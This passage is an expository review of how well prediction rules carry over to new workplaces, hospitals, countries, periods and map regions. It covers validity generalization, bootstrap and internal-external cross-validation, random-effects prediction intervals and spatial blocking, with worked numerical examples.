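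Cascio and Aguinis advise employers who rely on pooled studies to show that their own jobs and circumstances resemble those in the studies. In a 1989 case against the Atlas Paper Box Company, a United States appeals court refused to accept a general intelligence test on the basis of validity generalization. Cascio and Aguinis report that the company had not analysed its jobs, and that its expert had neither visited the company nor read the studies behind the argument.

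### The re-estimates since 2022

In their best-known summary, published in 1998, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. They gave an average for each selection method but no measure of spread. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction for range restriction had made many of these averages too high.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that range restriction depends on the type of study. In a predictive study, researchers usually test applicants and later measure the performance of those the firm hired. Restriction can be severe, because the firm may have used the test to choose them. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees. The firm nearly always hired them on other grounds, so restriction should usually be slight. About 80% of the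 studies were concurrent, yet earlier meta-analyses commonly applied a correction derived from predictive studies to all of them. Dropping the range correction from the worked case above would lower its mean from 0.47 to 0.32.

The revised figures include the spread across settings. The last column gives the validity that a method should exceed in 90% of them.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
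|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Most of these hiring methods will probably have some validity in a new workplace, but the validity of a structured interview, for example, could be 0.18 or 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest describing it as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". They think it varies partly because interviews of very different quality are all called structured, and that employers can reduce this variation by designing their interviews well.

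Validity may also have changed over time. The data behind the 1998 figure for mental ability were at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century (40,740 people) and found a corrected mean validity of 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Sackett and colleagues relay one proposed explanation, that manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies while employers today put more weight on teamwork. If that is right, pooling the older studies could not have revealed the decline.

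Critics have mostly disputed the revised averages. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that 88% of the studies behind the revised average for mental ability used one government test battery, whose manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had compared those spreads with the spread in the whole working population and found substantial range restriction. They also cite evidence that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities, which would be surprising if only predictive studies suffered from range restriction. By their figures, applicants for a particular job vary only about 10% less than the working population. However, Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, identify using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools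 as a source of overprediction.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, object to the reliance on supervisors' ratings. In older data they reanalysed, mental ability had a validity of 0.49 when researchers measured performance with hands-on tests, but only 0.27 when they used ratings. The difference is a good defence of mental ability tests, but it also means a test's validity can change when a new workplace measures performance differently.

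Researchers have continued to argue over corrections for range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged what they took to be advice never to correct concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correction when the necessary information exists, but that studies often do not report how the firm chose its workers. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking of methods "flawed and misleading", partly because differences between methods may reflect different amounts of uncorrected restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these objections are unrelated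 to their principle of conservative estimation.

A mental ability test will usually have some value in a new workplace whether its mean validity is 0.51 or 0.31. This dispute therefore matters less for whether validity carries over than how much validity varies. The critics Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that uncorrected range restriction inflated the standard deviation in the recent data on mental ability, but even if they are right, the standard deviation would not be zero.

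### What a stable correlation leaves open

Even the stronger claim concerns only correlations. A fitted rule with one feature has the form "predicted Y = a + bX", where

b = r · SD(Y) / SD(X) and a = mean(Y) − b · mean(X).

The correlation r can stay exactly the same while the means and standard deviations change, and the right slope and intercept change with them.

Suppose that in one firm test scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, performance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation is 0.30. The best line for predicting performance from scores is 30 + 0.2 × score. The firm wants people with a predicted performance of at least 54, so it sets a cutoff of 120. A second firm has the same distribution of scores and the same correlation, but its performance measure has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5. Its best line is 35 + 0.1 × score,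 so applicants who score 120 will average 47 there. An applicant to the second firm would need a score of 190, six standard deviations above the mean, to have a predicted performance of 54.

If the second firm hires the highest scorers, none of this matters, because the test ranks applicants as well as it did in the first firm. Many employers use tests this way, which explains much of the appeal of validity generalization in hiring. But a stable correlation is not enough for anyone who relies on the predicted value itself or on a fixed cutoff.

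Researchers can pool slopes instead of correlations. Rafilson (1991), in *The Case for Validity Generalization*, notes that this may work better when the studies use comparable scales for both the test and performance. But even if the slopes were constant, the intercept would still be unknown.

Rules that combine several tests pose a further difficulty, because the best weight for each test depends on the validities of all the tests and on how they correlate with one another. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for six selection methods, first with the older validity estimates and then with their own. The weight on mental ability fell from 0.40 to 0.23, while the weight on biodata, which scores applicants' past experiences, rose from 0.06 to 0.26.

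## The view that internal validation suffices if place and time are modelled

A stable correlation does not supply the right intercept for a new workplace, but an analyst with individual records from many workplaces, hospitals or countries can estimate an intercept for each and see how much the intercepts differ. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, thinks analysts should do this instead of holding out some places or years for testing. He would fit one model to all the data, with terms for place and time, and check it with the bootstrap.

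### The cost of setting data aside

Part of the case concerns random splits. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, warns that with fewer than about 20,000 subjects, a second random split is likely to give a noticeably different result from the first. Some researchers who dislike a result try another split and don't report the first. Even after a good result, a sensible analyst will refit the model to all the data to improve it, which leaves the refitted model untested.

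Using the data to select the features makes this worse. A different split might have produced different features, so the test evaluates only one of the many models that the same process could have yielded.

Ewout Steyerberg, a biostatistician at Leiden University Medical Center, makes a similar case about small samples in *Validation in prediction research* (2018). He discusses a leukaemia study in which researchers fitted a model to 44 patients and tested it on 10 others. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had put exactly those three in its high-risk group, which corresponds to an AUC of 1. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

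Steyerberg simulated 100,000 such tests of a model whose true AUC was 0.70. With three relapses among ten patients, 6% of the tests gave a perfect AUC and 15% gave an AUC worse than chance. The middle 95% of results ranged from 0.29 to 1.00, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for 100 relapses and 0.67 to 0.73 for 500. He concludes that researchers with small samples should use every case to fit the model, estimate its performance by cross-validation or the bootstrap, and treat the study as exploratory.

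Because the bootstrap and a random split both estimate performance in P, the bootstrap can replace the split, but not a test in a different place or period, even a noisy one.

### Estimating the effect of place and time

Harrell has a separate argument against holding back a country or a period for testing. Suppose an analyst fits a rule to Swedish patients and tests it on Spanish ones. The rule predicts that 10% of the Spanish patients will die, but 15% do. Harrell thinks nobody should be surprised by such a failure, which he describes as "an indirect way of saying there are time or country effects".

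The analyst could have put the Spanish records into the model, along with a term for country. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up effects on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). If the Spanish patients all had the same features, the country term would be

ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.46.

With this term, the rule would predict the right number of deaths in both countries. If age also mattered more in Spain, for example, the analyst could add an interaction term that lets the weight on age differ by country.

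For Sweden and Spain this is clearly better than a failed test, because the analyst ends up with a rule that works in both. But the analyst has no held-back data left to show how the rule would do in a third country.

### The bootstrap correction for optimism

A model with more terms can overfit more, so Harrell wants a strict check on the whole process that produced it. The check estimates the model's optimism, the amount by which its performance on its own data exceeds its performance on new cases from P. Harrell's course notes, *Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, give the procedure:

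1. Fit the model to all n cases and calculate its performance on those same cases. This is its apparent performance.
2. Draw n cases at random from the sample, with replacement. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. On this new sample, repeat every step of the model-building that used the outcome, including any choice of features. Calculate how well the resulting model performs on the new sample.
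4. Apply the same model, unchanged, to the original n cases and calculate its performance there.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a hundred times or more, average the differences and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

The original sample stands in for the population here. Each bootstrap model overfits its own sample much as the final model overfits the original one, so the drop in performance from step 3 to step 4 estimates how much the final model's performance will drop on new cases.

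In one example from the notes, the apparent correlation between predicted and observed ranks is 0.50 and the average optimism is 0.06, so the corrected correlation is 0.44. A second version of the model used stepwise selection, which drops features that seem unimportant. This reduced overfitting slightly, with optimism falling to 0.05, but it discarded enough useful information to lower the apparent correlation to 0.47 and the corrected correlation to 0.42.

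Ten-fold cross-validation can do the same job, but Harrell estimates that it takes about 100 repetitions to match the bootstrap's precision.

The corrected figure, like a cross-validation score from random folds, describes how well the model performs for new patients at the hospitals already in the data. Any prediction for another hospital has to come from the model's terms for place.

### Predicting for a hospital outside the sample

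A model with a separate, unrelated term for each hospital offers no term for a new one. A random-effects model does, because it assumes that the hospitals' effects come from a common distribution. For a patient with features x at hospital j, it has the form

prediction = aⱼ + b·x, where aⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean α and variance τ².

The analyst estimates α, b and the between-site standard deviation τ. For a hospital outside the sample, the model uses the average effect α and adds the between-site variance τ² to the uncertainty.

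Suppose five hospitals have each treated 1,000 patients for the same condition, and a patient with average features stays 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 days respectively. The average is 8 days. The between-site variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, so the between-site standard deviation, τ, is about 1.6 days. The model predicts 8 days for a similar patient at a sixth hospital.

The sixth hospital's average is uncertain for two reasons. The hospital may differ from the general average, which contributes 2.5 to the variance, and the general average is estimated from only five hospitals, which adds 2.5/5 = 0.5. The total variance is 3.0, so the standard deviation is 1.7 days. Because τ is also estimated from only five values, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.2 to 12.8 days.

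A model that ignored hospitals would treat the 5,000 patients as independent and estimate the average stay at 8 days, give or take 0.1. Both models predict 8 days for the sixth hospital, but only the random-effects model realistically estimates how wrong that prediction could be.

Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, applied this method to 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario. They estimated the log-odds of death within a year for a reference patient, who was average on measures such as age and blood pressure and had none of the other risk factors. Across hospitals, the log-odds had a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.18. At a 91st hospital, this patient's predicted risk of death would be 22%, with a 95% range of about 17% to 29%.

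They concluded that baseline risk varied substantially between hospitals but found no strong evidence that the effects of the features did. The second finding is less secure, because the combined effect of the features was between 0.76 and 1.26 times its usual size in 95% of hospitals. At the lower end of that range, the rule would exaggerate the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients.

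### Few sites, unusual sites and later years

These predictions assume that the new hospital is another draw from the same distribution, so an interval based on five large teaching hospitals may not hold for a small rural one. Harrell accepts a similar limit, recommending the unified model for times and places that were "at least somewhat represented" in the data.

An analyst with data from only one hospital cannot estimate τ, because they cannot separate that hospital's effect from the general average. With three or four hospitals, the estimate is very rough. The figures below assume that hospital effects are normally distributed and that each hospital has enough patients to make its sampling error negligible.

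| Hospitals in the data | 95% interval for the true τ, in multiples of the estimate | 95% interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | average ± 5.0 × estimated τ |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | average ± 3.6 × estimated τ |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | average ± 3.0 × estimated τ |
| 90 | 0.9 to 1.2 | average ± 2.0 × estimated τ |

More patients from the same three hospitals would not narrow these intervals.

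Debray, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models*, add that with few studies it is hard to check whether the effects follow the assumed distribution. In that case, they suggest estimating a separate intercept for each study. Someone must then choose an intercept for each new population. The average intercept may be far from the right value. Another option is to use the intercept from the study that most resembles the new population.

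Someone who knows how common the outcome is in the new population can calculate an intercept instead. If 15% of patients there have the outcome, and the rule measures each feature as a difference from its local average, the intercept is about ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. This correction is simple and useful, but it requires information about outcomes in the new population, which internal validation does not provide.

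Time is harder to handle than place. Austin and colleagues had data from two periods, 1999–2001 and 2004–2005, and found that the odds of death were 11% lower in the second after adjusting for patient characteristics. The model has a term for each of these periods but none for 2014. The data are equally consistent with the log-odds continuing to fall at the same rate and with the improvement stopping in 2005. A patient with a 22% risk in the second period would have a risk of about 18% ten years later under the first assumption and still 22% under the second.

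Treating years, like hospitals, as random draws would give a prediction for 2014, but it would assume that years have no trend and that no new treatment makes later years unlike earlier ones. In *Don't Hold Out On Me*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) recommends spreading data collection over time so that the model can estimate trends. He also warns that someone who has one week of data and wants to predict a year ahead may get answers that depend strongly on priors, the assumptions a Bayesian analyst makes before seeing the data.

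### Harrell's reply about external tests

A single external test set has much the same weakness. Harrell notes that external validation can be imprecise unless both the training and test samples are huge. When analysts have used the data to choose the model's features, he calls the validation an "example validation", because it tests one of many possible models on one of many possible samples.

Likewise, one external hospital is a single draw from the distribution of hospitals. If patients there stay two days longer than the rule predicts, patients at the next hospital may still stay two days less than it predicts. An analyst with one derivation hospital and one external hospital has only two values from which to estimate τ, and the 95% interval for a third hospital would be their average plus or minus nearly 16 times that estimate.

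This is a good reply to anyone who takes one successful external test as proof that a rule works everywhere. It is much weaker when doctors will use the rule at the external hospital itself, because the test then provides direct evidence about Q.

Harrell sees value in external validation. In his notes, he suggests a ranking of nine approaches to validation, from worst to best, with strong internal validation fifth. A large external test by the original researchers ranks above it, and the best is a test by an independent team on new data from different instruments. His working definition of external validation requires a sample that was not available when the researchers published the model. He mainly objects to holding back data that the analyst already has.

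### Where Steyerberg differs

Steyerberg agrees that random splitting is wasteful, but puts more weight on later tests. His example is MammaPrint, which uses the activity of 70 genes to classify breast cancers. The relative risk between its high-risk and low-risk groups was 18 in the original publication, which used 78 patients to develop the test and 19 to validate it. It was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial with 6,693. Steyerberg argues that realistic expectations of a new model require validation studies of adequate size, with at least 100 patients who have the outcome.

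He thinks average performance is no longer the interesting quantity in very large samples. With more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 features, optimism is negligible, so a random split or the bootstrap would correct very little. He cites risk scores that researchers developed on hundreds of general practices and tested on hundreds of others. Such data could show how much a score's performance varies between practices, which a single average hides.

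Terms for place do not fully answer this question. They describe how baseline risk and the effects of features vary, but as Austin and colleagues note, they do not provide an overall measure of performance such as the AUC. *Geographic and temporal validity of prediction models* (2016), a companion study of the same heart-failure patients, therefore used the bootstrap for internal validity and meta-analysis for differences between hospitals. Steyerberg's recommendations for large data sets include leaving out each part of the data in turn, such as a whole practice, and testing the rule on it.

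## The view that a rule must be tested on groups it was not fitted to

Steyerberg's advice to leave out one whole practice at a time reflects a common view among medical statisticians that the best way to learn how a rule performs at other hospitals is to test it on hospitals that supplied none of the data used to fit it. They think the same about other countries, studies and periods.

### Reproducibility and transportability

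In 1999 Amy Justice and colleagues distinguished two ways in which a medical prediction rule can work for new patients. A rule is reproducible if it predicts accurately for new patients from the population it was derived from. It is transportable if it predicts accurately for patients from "a different but plausibly related population". *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* quotes this definition. Mosier's cross-validation is a test of reproducibility, and his validity-generalization is a test of transportability.

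Justice and colleagues also divided transportability by what changes. The new patients may come from a different period or place, their hospital may measure the features or outcome differently, or the patients themselves may be of a different kind, such as people with milder disease. A rule that still predicts well after one of these changes may predict poorly after another.

*Prognosis and prognostic research* (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a rule for identifying patients who are unlikely to have a blood clot in a deep vein. Among the patients the rule cleared, 3% had a clot in Canadian secondary care, compared with 12% in Dutch primary care. Both the country and the kind of patient differed, so this comparison cannot show which mattered.

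Justice and colleagues used "generalizability" to cover both reproducibility and transportability, but Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, reserve it for a move to a larger population that includes the original one. In their terms, a rule fitted to patients in Manchester hospitals is generalisable if it performs well across all British hospitals, and transportable if it performs well in primary care.

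TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical prediction rules, has an extension for data from several hospitals or studies. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain that an external validation may use patients from a later period, another hospital or country, another care setting, or another group, such as children instead of adults. A random split of one data set is not external validation, although researchers often present it as such. Debray and colleagues also find the word "validation" misleading because it suggests that a rule passes or fails, when the aim is to measure how well it performs.

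The *BMJ*'s current guidance, which Harrell co-wrote, is partly consistent with his position. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) say that researchers developing a rule should generally use all their data to fit it. They call some journals' refusal to publish a new rule without an external validation "outdated and misinformed" because it encourages tests on small or unsuitable samples. They think an immediate external test may be unnecessary if the sample used to fit the rule is large and represents the target population.

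But they also want later studies to test the rule on new data from each population where people intend to use it. In one such study, Collins and Altman found that the Framingham risk score, which official British guidance then recommended, overestimated cardiovascular risk in men of all ages. Collins and colleagues recommend leave-one-group-out cross-validation when developing a rule. This largely avoids Harrell's objection about wasted data, because the analyst sets each group aside only temporarily and fits the final rule to all of them.

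### Leave-one-group-out cross-validation

Medical researchers call this method internal-external cross-validation. The version below, for K groups, combines the accounts of Collins and colleagues and de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*:

1. Hold out one group with all its cases.
2. On the other K − 1 groups, repeat every step used to build the final rule, including any choice of features or settings.
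3. Apply the resulting rule to the held-out group. Record its discrimination and calibration there, with a standard error for each.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Pool the K results with a random-effects model, which estimates the average performance and the between-group standard deviation, τ.
6. Report the average together with a prediction interval, the range in which performance in a new group will probably fall.
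7. If the results are good enough, fit the final rule to all K groups.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when the analyst uses a second, inner round of cross-validation to choose settings. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise keeping groups whole in the inner folds too. Otherwise the analyst may choose settings that help the rule recognise individual patients or hospitals, which will not help with new ones.

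If the rule has a separate intercept for each group, the analyst must choose one for the held-out group in step 3. Calculating it from the frequency of the outcome in that group usually makes calibration look better than using the average intercept, but the result then applies to a rule already adjusted to local conditions. The test is fair only if future users will make the same adjustment.

In step 5, a plain average would give a practice with three cases of a disease as much influence as one with six hundred. The random-effects model, applied here to performance instead of baseline risk, gives group k a weight of 1/(sₖ² + τ²), where sₖ² is the sampling variance of its result. Large groups therefore count for more, but less so when real differences are large. The 95% prediction interval for a new group is

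μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where μ is the estimated average performance, SE is its standard error and t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. With many groups, t is about 2. The confidence interval for the average leaves out τ², so it can be very narrow even when performance varies widely.

Sometimes a rule's performance varies little between held-out groups. Researchers fitted the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate, to 74,944 patients from nine regions of the United Kingdom. Collins and colleagues report that its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever region the researchers held out.

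### Heart failure in 225 practices

Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, used the method to compare eight prediction rules on the records of 871,687 people aged 55 or over at 225 general practices in England, holding out each practice in turn. About 5% of these people developed heart failure during a median follow-up of nearly six years.

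The simplest rule used age, sex, smoking and ethnicity. Another added deprivation, body mass index, cholesterol and creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function). A more flexible version had 66 coefficients, because it allowed curved effects and let the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. The ranges in the table are 95% prediction intervals for a new practice.

| Rule | Average AUC | AUC in a new practice | Average cases per 100 predicted | Cases per 100 predicted in a new practice |
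|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 96 | 60 to 153 |
| 8 features | 0.81 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 95 | 64 to 141 |
| 8 features, 66 coefficients | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 94 | 57 to 153 |

All three rules rank patients fairly well almost everywhere, but their predicted risks may be far too high or too low in a particular practice. If the eight-feature rule predicts 100 cases of heart failure within five years, the practice might see 64 or 141. Ordinary cross-validation would not have shown this variation between practices.

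More patients from the same practices would hardly narrow these ranges. Takada and colleagues pooled the AUC on the log-odds scale, where the eight-feature rule averaged 1.44, with a standard error of 0.012 and a τ of 0.156. The interval for a new practice is therefore 1.44 ± 0.31, and almost all of its width comes from real differences between practices. Takada and colleagues conclude that local adjustment may be unavoidable however much data researchers use to develop a rule.

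Missing data weaken these results. Smoking status was missing for 66% of people and cholesterol for 72%, and the researchers filled the gaps with a method that may have favoured the simpler rules. They therefore ran a second study with more complete data, on 16,280 stroke patients from 14 countries. Including curved effects and interactions again did not improve discrimination. Adding features raised the average AUC but made it vary more between countries.

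Ploddi and colleagues describe a study that also found calibration harder to carry over than discrimination. The researchers combined rules fitted to four of five American healthcare databases and tested the combination on the fifth. Combining the rules improved discrimination in the fifth database, but calibration there remained poor.

De Jong and colleagues use the held-out results to build the rule as well as test it. Their procedure adds a feature only if this improves a score that combines high average performance with low variation between groups. This may produce a rule that performs more consistently across groups, but the selected rule's score will be somewhat optimistic because the same results were used to choose the rule. Stone added a separate assessment to his own method of choosing for this reason.

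### When there are only a few groups

Few studies have close to 225 groups. In *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (2019), Wynants, Kent and colleagues examined 50 studies that used data from several centres to develop cardiovascular prediction rules. The median number of centres was ten, and 39 of the 50 analyses did not account for the grouping.

Baygin and colleagues use a teaching example to show what an analyst with data from three centres might miss. Its results are invented, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. Each centre contributes 200 examinations, half from people with the condition, and the centres' devices produce systematically different measurements.

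| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten random folds that mix the centres | 93.0% |
| Centre 1 held out | 89.0% |
| Centre 2 held out | 80.0% |
| Centre 3 held out | 61.0% |

Accuracy in the mixed folds ranges only from 91.7% to 95.0%, which would make an analyst too confident about new centres. At centre 3, the rule misses 43 of the 100 people with the condition and raises a false alarm for 35 of the 100 without it. The average accuracy over the three held-out centres, 76.7%, does not describe any of them well.

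In real data, part of such a fall could come from fitting the rule to fewer cases. Here, holding out a centre leaves 400 examinations for fitting, while ten-fold cross-validation leaves 540. But the smaller number would affect all three centres in much the same way, so it could not easily explain a gap of 28 percentage points between centres 1 and 3.

Sampling error explains little of that gap either, and τ is about 14 percentage points. But three centres, like three hospitals in Harrell's kind of model, are too few for a useful prediction about a fourth. De Jong and colleagues warn that no current method reliably estimates variation between groups when there are fewer than ten groups. Baygin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each centre's result separately and looking for the cause of any poor result.

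More centres help only if they resemble the places where people will use the rule. Of the 50 studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not describe the clinical settings or types of centre that supplied the data, so readers could not tell where the results might apply.

### Deriving the split from the intended use

Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, think many validation studies go wrong by failing to specify their estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. They examined 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to report an external validation. Seventeen only discussed external validation as future work, 50 stated specifically what kind of change they were testing, and the other 23 were vague about it.

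Their framework works backwards from the planned use of the rule:

1. Specify the outcome to predict, the rule or fitting method under test, and the measure of performance.
2. Describe the patients, clinical context and technical conditions in which people will use the rule, and do the same for the data used to fit it.
3. State how the two must differ. For example, the new patients may have to come from a country that supplied no data.
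4. Write down the closest version of this test that the available data allow, and split the data accordingly.
5. List the remaining differences between that test and the planned use. These make up the validation gap.

Alpers and Westphal tried the framework on the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients between 1991 and 1996. They used the five countries with the most patients: the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Poland. The task was to predict death within 14 days from 21 features, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Different plans for using the rule lead to different splits:

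| Planned use | Data for fitting | Data for testing |
|---|---|---|
| New patients like those in the data | A random four-fifths | The other fifth |
| All five countries, a year later | One year | The next year |
| A new country | Four countries | The fifth country |
| A new country, a year later | Four countries in one year | The fifth country in the next year |
| A separate rule for each country, a year later | One country in one year | The same country in the next year |

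To measure the effect of moving to a new country, Alpers and Westphal set one country aside and divided the patients from the other four into five random folds. They fitted a rule to four folds and tested it on both the remaining fold and the country they had set aside. Because both tests use the same rule, a smaller derivation sample cannot explain the difference between them, as it can in the usual comparison between random folds and held-out groups. They repeated this for each of the five folds and each of the five countries, which gave 25 comparisons.

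Moving a prediction rule to a new country changed its AUC by −0.012 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.051 to 0.028, so the average loss may be zero or as much as 0.05. But the change varied among comparisons, and sampling error accounted for only about 27% of that variation. Alpers and Westphal interpret this as fairly strong variation between countries.

A second analysis estimated the AUC of a rule fitted to 5,000 patients. The AUC was 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.83) for new patients from the same countries and 0.77 (0.67 to 0.88) for patients from a new country. The interval was about twice as wide for the new country, so in this trial, moving to a new country mainly made performance harder to predict and may have had little effect on the average.

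The result may not hold for ordinary care. Every country in the trial followed the same protocol, which probably made their patients and records more alike than usual. The trial also assigned aspirin and heparin at random, whereas doctors using the rule would choose treatments to suit each patient, perhaps partly based on the predicted risk. No split of the trial data can test the effect of that difference, so the effect remains in the validation gap. The framework identifies such differences but does not yet measure how serious they are.

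### Which groups to hold out

The same data can often be grouped in several ways, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, studied AI agents that operate microscopes. They recorded 1,949 runs, covering 53 test tasks and 105 configurations, each with its own combination of language model, number of agents and many other settings. They then fitted a random forest to predict whether a run would succeed.

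The first test held out whole configurations, so the forest had to predict how an unfamiliar configuration would do on familiar tasks, and the AUC was 0.78. The second test held out whole tasks, and the AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than chance.

The forest's most useful feature had been the task's identity. Nearly every working configuration could complete simple tasks such as moving the microscope's stage, while most failed at long workflows, so knowing the task was often enough to predict the result. Johnson and Abshire removed this feature when they held out tasks, so the two analyses differ in more than their folds. But a new task's label could not have helped, because the forest would have had no earlier runs of that task to learn from.

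A laboratory can expect roughly the first figure when it tries a new configuration on its usual tasks, but should expect the second on a new kind of task. Similarly, rules for predicting who will benefit from antipsychotic drugs have done well on held-out patients from the same clinical trial and badly on patients from other trials.

Groups can be nested. A hospital has many patients, each patient has two eyes, and each eye may have several scans. Baygin and colleagues note that holding out single eyes is reasonable if doctors will use the rule on a patient's second eye after examining the first. A test for new patients must exclude both eyes of each held-out patient from the fitting data, and a test for new hospitals must exclude every patient from each held-out hospital.

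### The ecologists' dispute over spatial blocks

Choosing groups is harder for maps, because land is not already divided the way patients are divided among hospitals. Ecologists often measure a quantity, such as the amount of wood in a forest, at a few thousand sites and use satellite images and climate records to predict it everywhere else. Nearby sites tend to be alike, and a site in a random fold usually has close neighbours among the sites used for fitting.

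In 2017 David Roberts and colleagues argued that random folds make spatial models look more accurate than they are, and recommended holding out whole blocks of land instead. The block size depends on the problem. For the world map of disease risk in *The overlapping global distribution of dengue, chikungunya, Zika and yellow fever*, researchers divided the land into about 1,000 squares, each 500 km wide, and sorted the squares into 100 folds.

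Sites at the edge of a block can still have neighbours just across the boundary. *The forestecology R package for fitting and assessing neighborhood models* uses a buffer to deal with this. When users test a model of tree growth on one part of a forest, they exclude all trees within 7.5 metres of that part from the fitting.

Blocking can greatly change the results, as Pierre Ploton and colleagues showed in 2020 with a model of forest biomass in central Africa, based on an inventory of 11.8 million trees. With random folds, the model seemed to explain more than half the variation in biomass. When they separated the test sites from the training sites by distance, it explained almost none. The drop in performance is usually smaller. In *AgriOptNet*, a study of soil and crops, a model that sorted plots by soil risk had an accuracy of 99.8% with random folds and 92.7% with spatial blocks, although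 its average calibration error nearly quadrupled.

Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that the lower accuracy figure, which comes from holding out large blocks, is often the wrong one. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over the whole mapped area. If the survey sites cover that area well, most places on the map are close to a site, and holding out large blocks tests the model on a much harder task than the one it will perform. In their experiment with biomass maps, random folds gave less biased estimates than spatial blocks. When the sites were strongly clustered, random folds overestimated accuracy, but blocks underestimated it by more. They recommended measuring the outcome at a random sample of places across the map, which gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy without any model of how places resemble one another.

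A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose biomass has a variance of 1, its correlation between two places d kilometres apart is e^(−d/50), and the survey sites form a grid with 5 km spacing. A rule predicts the biomass of a place from the nearest surveyed site, moving the prediction towards the overall average as the distance grows. If the correlation at that distance is ρ, the best such prediction has a mean squared error of 1 − ρ².

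| Place to predict | Distance to the nearest usable site | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A typical gap between survey sites | 2 km | 0.08 |
| A survey site in a random fold | 5 km | 0.18 |
| The middle of a held-out 500 km block | 250 km | 1.00 |
| A region far outside the survey | 250 km | 1.00 |

Random folds somewhat overestimate the error when a map is used to fill in the gaps between survey sites, and blocks overstate it more than tenfold. When the map is extended to a region 250 km away, blocks estimate the error correctly, while random folds make a useless rule look good. Wadoux and colleagues had the first use in mind. The warnings from Roberts and Ploton matter most for the second, which is common in global maps because large parts of the world have few survey sites or none.

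Many maps combine the two uses, with some areas full of sites and others empty, so no single block size suits the whole map. One response is to weight the held-out sites so that they resemble the mapped area, which requires assumptions about what the surveyed and unsurveyed areas share. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed in 2021 that mapmakers should instead limit their claims to places that resemble the training data. For each place on the map, their method finds the most similar training site, giving more weight to the features that most affect the model's predictions. It then compares the difference between the place and that site with the differences between held-out and training sites during cross-validation. Where the difference is unusually large, the cross-validation score does not apply, and the mapmaker should mark the place as outside the model's "area of applicability".

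Comparing a new place's features with those in the training data is a sensible safeguard against covariate shift, but it cannot detect concept shift. Two valleys may have the same rainfall, temperature and soil, so that the model seems equally applicable to both, while one holds far less wood because people have logged it for decades. If the features do not include logging, only measuring the wood in that valley will reveal the error.

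## The view that stated assumptions can stand in for new outcome data

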